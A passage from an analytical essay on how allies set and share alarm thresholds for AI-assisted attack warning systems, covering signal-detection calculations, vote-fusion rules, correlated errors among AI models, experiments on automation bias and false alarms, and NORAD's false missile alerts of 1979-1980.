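The losses are per million events, and each ally's column is in units of its own false alarms, so readers can compare them down a column but not across a row. Compared with each ally's own best threshold, counting false alarms equally raises A's loss by 6% and makes B's more than four times as large. Counting misses equally raises B's loss by 4% and A's by 83%. B would rather have no warning system than share A's threshold, or even the joint threshold of 20.

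*Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, by Li, Rosen and Suen, presents an economic model of two people who must reach one decision, with an explicit weight for each member in the joint rule. Every threshold between 10 and 500 is best for some pair of weights. Choosing the unit for adding up losses from errors therefore amounts to choosing the weights, and statistics can't determine which weights are fair.

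The allies could use money as a common unit. Suppose a false alarm costs A €100,000 and costs B €1 million, because it closes a busier airport. Given their cost ratios, a miss then costs A €100 million and B €20 million, and the joint threshold is about 92. But a finance ministry can price a closed airport far more easily than a missed attack, and the allies would still have to agree that a euro lost in one country counts the same as a euro lost in the other.

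### Reading a partner's alarm

A's and B's systems use the same classifier and might both display the word "hostile", but their alarms are not equally strong evidence of an attack. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the system's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is about 66 for A and about 1,600 for B. If the chance that an attack is under way is one in 10,000 before the alarm, it rises to about one in 150 after an alarm from A, or about one in 7 after an alarm from B.

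Suppose A passes its alarms to B, and B's officers assume that A uses a threshold like their own. They will overestimate the odds of an attack by a factor of about 24. B considers an alarm worthwhile once the odds are better than 1 to 20. A's alarm raises the odds only to 1 to 152, so B should not act on that evidence alone. But its officers would believe the odds were about 1 to 6 and would launch.

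Allies can also misread silence. When A's system stays silent, the odds of an attack fall to about a quarter of what they were, but when B's stays silent, they fall only to about 72%, because B's system misses most attacks. If A treats B's silence like silence from its own system, it will be far too reassured.

To interpret a partner's alarm, an ally needs to know the system's operating point, meaning its detection and false-alarm rates. A threshold score such as 62.7 isn't enough unless the ally also knows how the scores are distributed. The likelihood ratio at the threshold isn't enough either. A's threshold has a likelihood ratio of 10, but its average alarm has a ratio of 66 because some events score well above the threshold.

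If the allies share scores, they avoid these problems. A's loss is 34,900 and B's is 1,610, the lowest each can achieve with this classifier. If B has no sensor and receives only A's alarms, no alarm is strong enough for B to act on, and its loss is 2,000, the same as with no warning system. If A has no sensor and depends on B's alarms, its loss is 71,800, about twice its loss with shared scores. Receiving only alarms is therefore worse for the ally that gives more weight to misses.

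Sharing scores helps more when each ally has its own sensor and the two sensors err independently. The allies can then multiply the two likelihood ratios for each event, which raises *d′* from 3 to 4.2. A's lowest cost falls to about 9,600 and B's to about 680. Sharing only votes preserves less of the information. Rhim and Goyal (2012) point out in *Keep Ballots Secret* that when many members with normally distributed noise decide by majority vote, their effective signal-to-noise ratio is 2/π, or about 64%, of what it would be if they shared their full observations.

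### "Either", "both" and "majority"

Still, allies often combine finished alarms, because alarms are quick to send and reveal less about the sensor. The simplest fusion rules count votes. The "either" rule requires an alarm from at least one detector, the "both" rule requires alarms from two, and the "majority" rule requires alarms from more than half, such as two out of three.

Suppose that the detectors err independently, so that for harmless objects and attacks alike, an error by one doesn't change the chance that the other errs too. A single detector at A's setting catches 77% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. Both detectors miss an attack with probability 0.23 × 0.23, or about 5%, so the "either" rule, which raises the alarm when at least one detector fires, catches 95% of attacks. Its false-alarm rate is nearly twice that of one detector. The "both" rule, which requires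 both to fire, catches 0.77 × 0.77, or 59%, of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.014%.

| Rule, with every detector at A's setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 77% | 1.2% | 34,900 | 12,100 |
| Either of two | 95% | 2.3% | 28,600 | 23,300 |
| Both of two | 59% | 0.014% | 41,100 | 960 |
| Majority of three | 86% | 0.041% | 14,100 | 680 |

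With two detectors, ally A prefers to sound the alarm when either one fires, and ally B prefers to wait until both do. Requiring two of three detectors to fire suits both allies better than either of these rules, since it catches more attacks than a single detector and raises about a thirtieth as many false alarms. Adding a third independent sensor may therefore do more to settle a disagreement over the threshold than any compromise between 62.7 and 75.7.

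With one detector, B preferred no system to one that used A's threshold. Under "both", where two detectors must agree, B's ideal threshold for each is a score of about 62, almost exactly what A would choose on its own. An ally that objects to its partner's threshold may therefore drop its objection once it learns how the system combines the alarms.

### When detectors share their mistakes

The table assumes the two detectors' errors are independent. If both allies instead install the same classifier and feed it the same radar track, the two detectors always agree. The "either" and "both" rules then each give 77% and 1.2%, the same as one detector, even though two countries have confirmed the alarm.

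Partial overlap is more realistic and harder to notice. Suppose that whenever one detector errs on an event, the other makes the same error half the time. The "either" rule then catches 88% of attacks instead of 95%. Under the "both" rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.014% to 0.58%, about 43 times as high. With independent detectors, a double alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4,300 and raises its probability to 30%. With half the errors shared, it multiplies the odds by about 110 and raises the probability to only 1.1%. B should launch only if the detectors are independent, but its officers would see the same two alarms either way.

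The best measurements of how much AI models share their mistakes come from language models, which researchers can test by the hundred. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to a second set of 14,042, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In the second set, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two products.

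A defence ministry that buys from two vendors to get a second opinion may not get an independent one, because the vendors' models may share training data or be built from the same earlier model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not reduce that similarity much.

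Averaging the outputs of *N* detectors whose errors have a correlation of *r* reduces the random error as much as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 of them were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. By the formula, adding more models could not raise that above 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested one forecasting model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, so the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three people are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5.

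If the errors in the two allies' sensors had a correlation of 0.59, sharing scores would raise *d′* from 3 to only about 3.4. A's lowest cost would be about 24,900, compared with 9,600 if the errors were independent, so the correlation would remove about three fifths of the benefit of sharing.

Voting can even reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they outvoted the ones that were right. Shared errors are a problem outside language models too. The COVID-19 forecasts in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) beat a simple baseline by 34% when combined, far less than independent errors would have allowed, although bias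 in the individual forecasts also contributed to the shortfall.

None of these numbers applies directly to radar. Unlike two language models, two warning sensors can differ physically, and this probably matters more than who wrote the software. A flock of geese that looks like a drone on one country's radar may well look like a drone on another's, while a camera or microphone would mistake other things for drones. Allies make their errors more alike when they pool their recorded tracks to train better classifiers, or install one jointly trained model as the AUKUS partners did in their 2024 trial. Each classifier may improve while becoming less useful as a check on the others.

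Allies can measure how much their detectors' errors overlap by recording which events each detector gets wrong in a joint exercise. Exchanging overall hit rates and false-alarm rates isn't enough, because two detectors with identical rates can share all their errors or very few.

### How a team should set its thresholds

Since at least the 1980s, engineers have studied networks of voting sensors under the name distributed detection. When a sensor sends only "yes" or "no", its best threshold depends on what the other sensors do and on the fusion rule, which combines their votes. The 2013 survey *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* describes setting the local and overall thresholds together as one of the field's major difficulties.

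In the table of fusion rules, every detector wrongly kept the threshold that A would choose if it had only one detector. Rhim and Goyal give the correct threshold for a team whose members have equally good, independent sensors and weigh errors the same way. A member's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes do not already decide it, so each member should choose its threshold as though that were the case. The required likelihood ratio is the one for a lone decision maker, multiplied by the probability that the other votes leave the outcome undecided if the event is harmless, and divided by the same probability if it is an attack.

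Suppose both allies now accept A's cost ratio of 1,000 and combine two detectors under the "either" rule. One detector's alarm matters only if the other is silent, and that silence is mild evidence that nothing is wrong. Each alarm should therefore require stronger evidence than it would if the detector were used alone. The required likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 28, and the threshold from 62.7 to 66.2. Together the detectors then catch 88% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.89%, and the cost is 21,200, compared with 28,600 if both kept the old threshold.

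Under "both", one detector's alarm matters only if the other has also raised one, and that other alarm is itself strong evidence of an attack. The required ratio therefore falls to 0.8 and the threshold to 54.3. Each detector alone would now raise an alarm for nearly 8% of harmless events, a rate its crew would find unacceptable, but together they do so for only 0.58% and catch 89% of attacks. The cost is 17,100. With unadjusted thresholds, "both" was A's worst option, worse than a single detector, but with adjusted thresholds it is better than "either". An alliance that changes its fusion rule without adjusting its thresholds can therefore end up worse off.

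Rhim, Varshney and Goyal (2012) report in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Collaborative Distributed Hypothesis Testing* that under "either", each detector needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm as the number of detectors grows. With bell-curve noise, their analysis suggests that "majority" is the better rule for large teams. When the signal was the time until a particle decays, "either" gave the lowest average cost for a team of five. The best rule therefore depends on the shape of the score distributions as well as the costs.

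Rhim and Goyal prove that when members have equally good sensors, seeing each other's votes before casting their own makes no difference. Under the "either" rule, if the first ally stays silent, the odds of an attack fall to about 35% of what they were, so the second ally should demand more evidence. But the second ally is now the sole decision maker, so it can drop the allowance it had made for the first ally's vote. The two adjustments cancel, and the required ratio is still 28. The same happens for larger teams and for any rule that needs a fixed number of votes. For more than two members, the proof assumes that the first member doesn't change its threshold because others are watching, an assumption Rhim and Goyal checked numerically for teams of up to nine.

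The result changes when some sensors are better than others. Rhim and Goyal (2014), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion*, show that seeing earlier votes is still useless under "either" and "both", because a member's vote affects the outcome in only one situation and its threshold already assumes that situation. Under other rules, seeing earlier votes can help. In their example of a three-member majority vote, where the members' noise had standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, open voting beat secret voting in every order and worked best when the member with the second-best sensor voted first. The second-best sensor should also go first with four members and two votes needed. Rhim and Goyal left a general explanation of these patterns as an open problem.

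The rule counts a poor sensor's vote the same as a good one's. Open voting helps because members who see earlier votes can partly correct for this. An alliance could instead weight votes by sensor quality, but it would need to know every partner's operating point.

Rhim and Goyal's result for equal sensors applies to a group that makes one decision by vote, so it doesn't mean that allies should hide their alarms from one another. Rhim and Goyal note that seeing others' advice does help when a single member decides and the rest advise. Most shared warnings are closer to this arrangement, since each government decides for itself what to do. Rhim and Goyal also suspect that real people give too much weight to others' votes, so open voting could do harm in practice even though it is mathematically neutral.

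### When the members' costs differ

Both papers by Rhim and Goyal define a team as people who agree on how bad each error is. A and B don't agree, so the neat results no longer apply. Rhim, Varshney and Goyal consider a milder case, in which members agree on how bad each error is but estimate the base rate differently. Citing their earlier work on conflict in such groups, they say the group does worse than it could if each member optimises for itself. They propose that everyone minimise one weighted sum of the members' expected losses.

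When members accept such a common goal, differing estimates can help. Suppose five allies can each distinguish only four levels of threat when estimating the base rate. Rhim and colleagues show that if these allies place the boundaries between levels differently and share their readings, they can perform as well as five allies who all use the same 16-level scale.

Li and colleagues study the harder case, in which two members know that they weigh errors differently and each sees only its own evidence. They prove that the members can't fully share that evidence, because under any smooth rule for combining their reports, each gains by shading its own report towards the outcome it prefers. In equilibrium, they can report only in coarse categories, such as yes or no. The more their weights differ, the fewer categories they can use. When the difference is small enough, adding a third option, to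 abstain, makes both members better off.

Each member also sets its threshold to offset the other's. Solving the conditions in Li and colleagues' model for A and B, with one independent detector each, gives these thresholds:

| Rule | A's threshold | B's threshold | Joint hit rate | Joint false-alarm rate | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 63.2 | 80.3 | 79% | 1.0% | 31,300 | 10,600 |
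| Both | 40.1 | 73.4 | 37% | 0.021% | 63,500 | 1,480 |

Under the "both" rule, A's threshold falls to the average score of a harmless object, so A votes for an alarm on about half of all passing objects. A's officers know that B will block almost every alarm, so they vote yes on anything faintly suspicious, which leaves B to do the filtering. If A raised its threshold to 50 and B lowered its own to 72, both would be better off, with costs of about 59,000 for A and 1,290 for B. But neither can count on the other to stay there, because each would gain by moving its threshold back.

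Even so, Li and colleagues find that voting beats handing the decision to one member, if the members choose the right rule. Under "either", B's cost is 10,600, compared with 12,100 if it left the decision to A's detector, and A also does better. Under "both", A's cost is 63,500, compared with 71,800 if it left the decision to B. But B under "either" and A under "both" would each do better acting alone, since B's cost with its own detector is 1,610 and A's is 34,900.

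An ally may even prefer to send nothing. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel, 2019) models a sender who chooses how clear a signal to give and a receiver who then decides for both. The signal is practically always informative if the two have the same costs and beliefs, but it may carry no information if they don't. Suppose that B holds the only sensor, A decides for both, and B commits to its signal first. With the two allies' cost ratios and *d′* = 3, the paper's conditions imply that B should send nothing useful. Without evidence, A would never raise the alarm, and B's cost would be 2,000 instead of 12,100. If the roles were reversed, A would send B the clearest signal it could.

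The model leaves out the reasons a real ally would share data anyway, such as treaty duties and the hope of getting warnings in return. It also assumes A's decision binds B. If A's alarm launches only A's fighters, B loses little by sending its data.

In *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry*, Raghavan, Niazi and Johansson (2025) study the extreme case, rivals who want each other to be wrong. They find that each rival does best to report its true belief or the opposite with equal probability, and to judge the evidence by its own observations alone. Allies are much more like a team. They can also exchange scores from software that both have inspected, which leaves an officer no evidence to exaggerate. This removes much of the temptation to shade reports, though a government could still misstate its cost ratio.

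One advantage of weighing errors differently may be that allies gather more evidence. *Heterogeneity and Unanimity* (Zhao 2019) studies committees whose members must gather evidence before they vote, and finds that under a fixed voting rule, more polarised committees gather more of it. The best committee in that model mixes members with opposing interests and requires a unanimous vote. This suggests that A and B might invest more in sensors if they disagree about false alarms than if they agree, because each would want enough evidence to convince the other.

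## Experiments on how people set thresholds and respond to alarms

The calculations so far assume that whoever sets the threshold sets it correctly, and that the crew acts on every alarm worth acting on. Psychologists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, mostly on students, and found that people fall short of both in fairly predictable ways.

### People who set their own thresholds

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, put 72 engineering students in charge of quality control at a simulated factory. A sensor measured each product, and a light turned red if the reading was above a threshold and green if it was below. The light was the only information the students had about each product. They chose the threshold themselves and could move it after every ten products. Before each batch of 40, they learned how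 common faults were (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each type of error, either 120 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm or the reverse.

By the formula for the best threshold, the likelihood ratio required for a red light should fall 32-fold when the share of faulty products rises from 15% to 85%. The students lowered it about 7-fold on average. When the two costs were swapped, the ratio should have changed 5.8-fold, but the students changed it 1.6-fold. Psychologists call this tendency to move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough "sluggish beta", where beta is their symbol for the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

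A third of the students could also see the predictive values of each threshold they tried, meaning the share of red-lit products that would be faulty and the share of green-lit products that would be sound. Another third instead saw the hit rate, meaning the share of faulty products that would get a red light, and the share of sound products that would get a green light. The rest saw no rates.

| Rates on the screen | Change in required ratio, faults 15% to 85% | Change in required ratio, costs swapped | Average loss per product |
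|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 38-fold | 1.2-fold | 8.67 points |
| Hits and correct silences | 3.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 9.87 points |
| Best possible change | 32-fold | 5.8-fold | |

Students who saw no rates lost 11.75 points per product. Predictive values helped most, because they depend on the base rate and so immediately show the effect of faults becoming common. But students who watched them almost ignored the costs.

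In a second experiment, with 57 students, Botzer and colleagues started from one batch and made either faults more common or misses more expensive. They chose the two changes so that both called for the same new threshold, with a required ratio about 13 times lower. Students who saw predictive values on the screen lowered the ratio 18-fold when faults became more common but only 2.5-fold when misses became more expensive.

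This is a problem for allies, who may agree about the enemy and differ mainly over costs. In the previous section, ally A's cost ratio of 1,000 was 50 times ally B's, which put their best thresholds 13 points apart, at 62.7 and 75.7. If their officers responded to costs as weakly as the students in the first experiment, their thresholds would be only 3 or 4 points apart. Anyone who inferred the cost ratios from those thresholds would conclude that the two governments almost agreed about costs.

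When Botzer and colleagues asked the students how they had chosen their thresholds, a common answer was that they aimed for about 95% on one of the two rates and about 85% on the other. That works tolerably well in a factory where faults are common. For very rare faults, Botzer and colleagues predict that people watching predictive values would raise the threshold until most alarms were real, and would catch almost no faults. With the better classifier and one attack in 10,000 events, 80% of alarms are real only at a threshold of about 87.5, where the system catches 4% of attacks. Officers who watched hits and correct silences instead would aim for 95% correct silences, settle on a threshold of about 56 and hear some 50,000 false alarms in a million events. The same officers, with the same classifier and the same government, could therefore set thresholds about 30 points apart, depending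 on which rates the screen displayed. Botzer and colleagues leave open whether people would keep to this habit when faults are that rare.

An older experiment, by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen in 1998, produced results more favorable to human operators. According to Botzer and colleagues, people who adjusted their own warning threshold did nearly as well as people whose system set the best one automatically, although they moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. Both results can be true because small mistakes near the best threshold do little harm. Doubling ally A's required likelihood ratio from 10 to 20 raised its losses by only 6%.

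Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users could set a threshold correctly. They found two obstacles. Users react too strongly to false alarms, and they often can't collect the information they would need. Both obstacles are extreme for a warning crew, which hears every false alarm but lacks the feedback the factory students had, who learned after each product whether they had been right. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a model and setting them automatically wherever possible. Somebody still has to give the model a cost ratio, so this takes the decision away from the crew without settling whose costs count.

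The students could win at most about $7, and the fault rate was never below 15%. These experiments therefore can't show how an officer would set a threshold for an event that may never have happened in the officer's career. They do show a weakness in the judgement itself, which rarer threats and vaguer costs seem unlikely to correct.

### What false alarms do to the next response

The standard work on the "cry wolf" effect is the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). In Breznitz's experiments, volunteers expected an electric shock that the experimenter then called off, and they were less afraid when a second warning came. Later experiments also measured behaviour. In 1995, Getty, Swets and colleagues varied a warning's predictive value, the share of warnings that were real. Botzer and colleagues summarise the result as operators responding more slowly and less often when that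 share was lower.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, between a quarter and three quarters of which were real. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. This is usually a mistake. If a quarter of alarms are real and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to respond to all of them, but someone who matches probability responds to only a quarter and so ignores three quarters of the real threats.

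If ally A's crew did this, it would act on about 77 of the 11,800 alarms in every million events, because only about 0.65% of the alarms at A's threshold are real. It would stop, on average, one attack in 200. At B's threshold of 75.7, a crew with the same habit would stop nearly 4 attacks in 100. The less sensitive system would then protect people better, because its crew would act on a larger share of the alarms. Even at the best threshold for such a crew, a score of about 81, it would stop only 5 attacks in 100. These figures are only illustrative, since the laboratory alarms were real far more often than one time in 150, and a crew under orders to check every alarm would check most of them. But they show that a threshold calculated for an ideal crew can be badly wrong for a real one.

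The engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens has co-authored studies on both sides of whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer a cursor while an imperfect automatic monitor watched for faults in a second system. A monitor prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It made the students less ready to respond to its alarms and to rely on its silence, while a monitor prone to misses seemed to damage only their reliance on its silence. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, concluded that miss-prone alerts do more harm. They found that alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a concurrent task, and they consider higher false-alarm rates justified.

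The two results differ less than they seem to, because both come from tasks where real events were frequent. Ally B's best threshold gives 2.5 false alarms for every miss, which is within the range that Wickens and Colcombe's result supports. Ally A's best threshold gives about 500 false alarms for every miss, far above the ratio in any experiment described here, and the cry-wolf effect would matter most for A's crew.

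Telling crews the predictive value changes their behaviour, but researchers disagree about the direction. Botzer and colleagues cite Papastavrou and Lehto, who argued in 1996 that operators who know the figure will comply more, because they expect some false alarms and don't take them as a sign that the system is broken. They also cite an experiment by Bliss in which people who knew the figure were less likely to respond to every alarm. Both effects seem plausible. A figure of 60% may reassure a crew that had begun to doubt its system, while a figure of 0.65% would probably increase its doubts.

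Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, who judged written personality sketches, largely ignored base rates, but Botzer and colleagues' students, who saw the light and then its result dozens of times, took them into account. The students obeyed a red light more readily when faults were common and a green one more readily when faults were rare. They gave the base rate too much weight, because with those costs and fault rates they should always have followed the light, but they overruled it in 5% to 10% of cases. Several experimenters have also found that people work out predictive values better from counts than from percentages, so one ally would inform another better with "99 of these 10,098 alarms were real" than with "99% detection, 1% false alarms".

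### Following or overruling a machine's label

A crew can also err by believing a label too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence that the machine is accurate.

UC Merced (2024) reported a case of the first. Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist there, and colleagues asked people to identify targets in simulated life-or-death decisions, and a robot sometimes disagreed with their answers. The researchers had warned participants that the robot's abilities were limited, and its advice was random. Participants reversed their decisions 58.3% of the time in one experiment and 67.3% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, according to the Houston Herald.

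The largest experiment on aircraft labels found much less deference. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants looked at an aircraft for a few seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was their own side's or an enemy's. They could change their answer after hearing the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing, and its opinion was right or wrong at random.

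Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds when they got advice. When the adviser was an AI, participants least familiar with AI changed their answer 19% of the time, those with middling familiarity 29%, and the most familiar 22%. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none correctly.

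Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, however. The average participant got 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, which is close to guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing can rationally follow an extensively tested adviser. The experiment measures willingness to follow advice, only part of which is bias.

It also leaves open whether, say, Japanese and American operators would treat the same label differently. The nine countries include all three members of AUKUS and the three that share North Korean missile warnings, but Horowitz and Kahn use country only as a statistical control and give no results for individual countries.

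Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's answer against the picture. Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0%. In the rounds when the AI was wrong, after adjusting for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the figures were about 8% and 18%. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

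Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures are probably much too high. The AI was right in only about half the rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject its advice in nearly nine in ten of those. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the rounds where the AI was right, they had presumably already given the same answer. The finding about wrong advice doesn't have this problem.

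The comparison can't show why the cadets did better, because the groups differed in nationality, military training and exposure to AI. The cadets were all at an American academy in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before ChatGPT. Kahn and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that the gap in time matters little because identifying an aircraft from its outline requires no technical knowledge. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a few bonus points in an international relations course.

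A larger study of serving personnel found the opposite bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail about the evidence. They found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

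On the blog Schneier on Security, a reader contrasted this with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds to approve recommendations from Lavender, a system that lists suspected combatants. The reader wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching, which is a fair concern about any such experiment. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. If so, the important decision was the choice of threshold, which the operators did not make.

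### Whether training makes up for a bad threshold

A defence ministry could reply that this matters little, because a trained crew knows its system and will adjust for a threshold that is too low or too high. The West Point results partly support this, since the cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did.

But training can help only with alarms that sound. Given time, a crew can discard the bad alarms from a threshold that is too low, but when the threshold is too high, the crew gets no alarm and has nothing to correct. Researchers call this second failure an omission error. Kahn and colleagues' design couldn't test for it because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. An ally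 that relies on a partner's finished alarms faces the same risk and has no instruments of its own to check.

In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants had less time and saw less of the aircraft, and they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the AI's view. These rounds always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor visibility or fatigue. Kahn and colleagues excluded them from their error counts because participants sometimes couldn't have verified the answer. The cadets' advantage is therefore established only for cases in which they could check the AI's answer, and an alarm threshold matters least in those cases.

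Trained people also do not reliably lean towards the machine or away from it. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, and concluded that people may give an AI tool's data no weight. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a commander who follows personal judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI and is wrong can claim to have used the best tool available. Officers with careers to protect would therefore have a reason, which students in a simulated factory do not, to accept alarms and so whatever threshold the maker chose. Training can have the same effect, as it did for the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system.

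What officers say is a weaker guide to what they would do, but one survey bears on alliances. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, randomly varying the features of the AI systems described to them. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, non-lethal and under some human control, and also if it was subject to international oversight. Lushenko notes that a separate study of senior British officers found broadly similar considerations. This gives some reason to think that officers from close allies would accept shared rules for a classifier, but it doesn't show that they would respond to its alarms in the same way.

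### Groups that pool what they see

Robert Sorkin, a psychologist who had earlier collected cases of people switching off their alarms, spent years testing groups that, like coalitions, have a decision rule. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, Sorkin, Hays and West (2001) had groups look for a visual signal and decide together whether it was present. They compared each group with a statistically ideal one, which weights each member's judgement according to that member's accuracy. Group size, the members' skill, the overlap in their errors and the voting rule affected performance much as signal detection theory predicts.

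The groups fell further behind the ideal as they grew. Sorkin and colleagues traced this to effort. Members combined their judgements well enough, but each worked less hard at the individual task in larger groups. Analysts may slacken in the same way, though sensors don't. If ally A and ally B each have a *d′* of 3, sharing scores gives them a joint *d′* of 4.2. If knowing that another country is also looking lowered each ally's *d′* to 2.5, the joint *d′* would be 3.5, and more than half the gain would be lost.

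Whether pooling judgments helps can depend on how similar the partners' abilities are. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which pairs of people had to agree on which of two displays contained a faint target. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member alone, provided they could talk freely, while pairs with very different abilities did worse. Bahrami and colleagues explain both results by supposing that partners tell each other how confident they are and treat equal confidence as equally good evidence. Allies with unequal radars would make the same mistake if they compared labels such as "probably hostile" without knowing how often each side's label had been right.

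The volunteers in these experiments all wanted a correct answer. Groups whose members lose different amounts from a miss or a false alarm would be a much closer model of A and B. Li and colleagues' theory predicts that such members will bias their reports and shift their thresholds to offset one another. An experiment could test this cheaply with students and two payoff tables, and it would be more informative about allied warning than another study of people who face the same losses.

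## False missile warnings from 1960 to 1995

The best public data on how trained crews treat real alarms comes from NORAD, the joint command through which the United States and Canada watch for air and missile attack. An American general led it, and the senior Canadian officer was second in command, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a GAO audit for Congress. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated after two false alarms in June 1980, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts the system's alarms from January 1979 through that month. The counts give only half of the system's operating point, how often it raised an alarm when there was no attack, because no attack occurred that it could have caught or missed.

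### Three conferences, three thresholds

When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at four command posts conferred by telephone. The posts were NORAD in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. If the evidence grew stronger, more senior people joined.

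| Conference | Who takes part | Number in 18 months | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 | 3.5 hours |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 | 3.7 days |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 | 4.5 months |
| Missile attack | The President and all senior officials | 0 | |

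The three kinds of conference are in effect three rising thresholds. A false alarm at the first takes up a few minutes of a few officers' time. A threat assessment conference wakes generals and starts protective steps, such as sending up the aircraft from which commanders would run a war. In a missile attack conference, a president would have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons. As with Ralston's five labels for aircraft, each more drastic response needs stronger evidence.

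The lowest threshold has to be very low. Hart and Goldwater write that the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch but not so sensitive that they swamp the crews with irrelevant detections, and they call this balance "a continuing problem". Some of the routine conferences weren't prompted by alarms, because the officers also conferred when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor.

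Routine conferences rose from about 4 a day in 1979 to 12 a day in the first half of 1980, and possible threats rose from one every 4.7 days to one every 2.6 days. Hart and Goldwater don't explain the increase. A lower threshold would produce it, but so would more Soviet launches or more work on the sensors. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate in the strict sense from these figures, because nobody published how many harmless events the system examined without raising an alarm.

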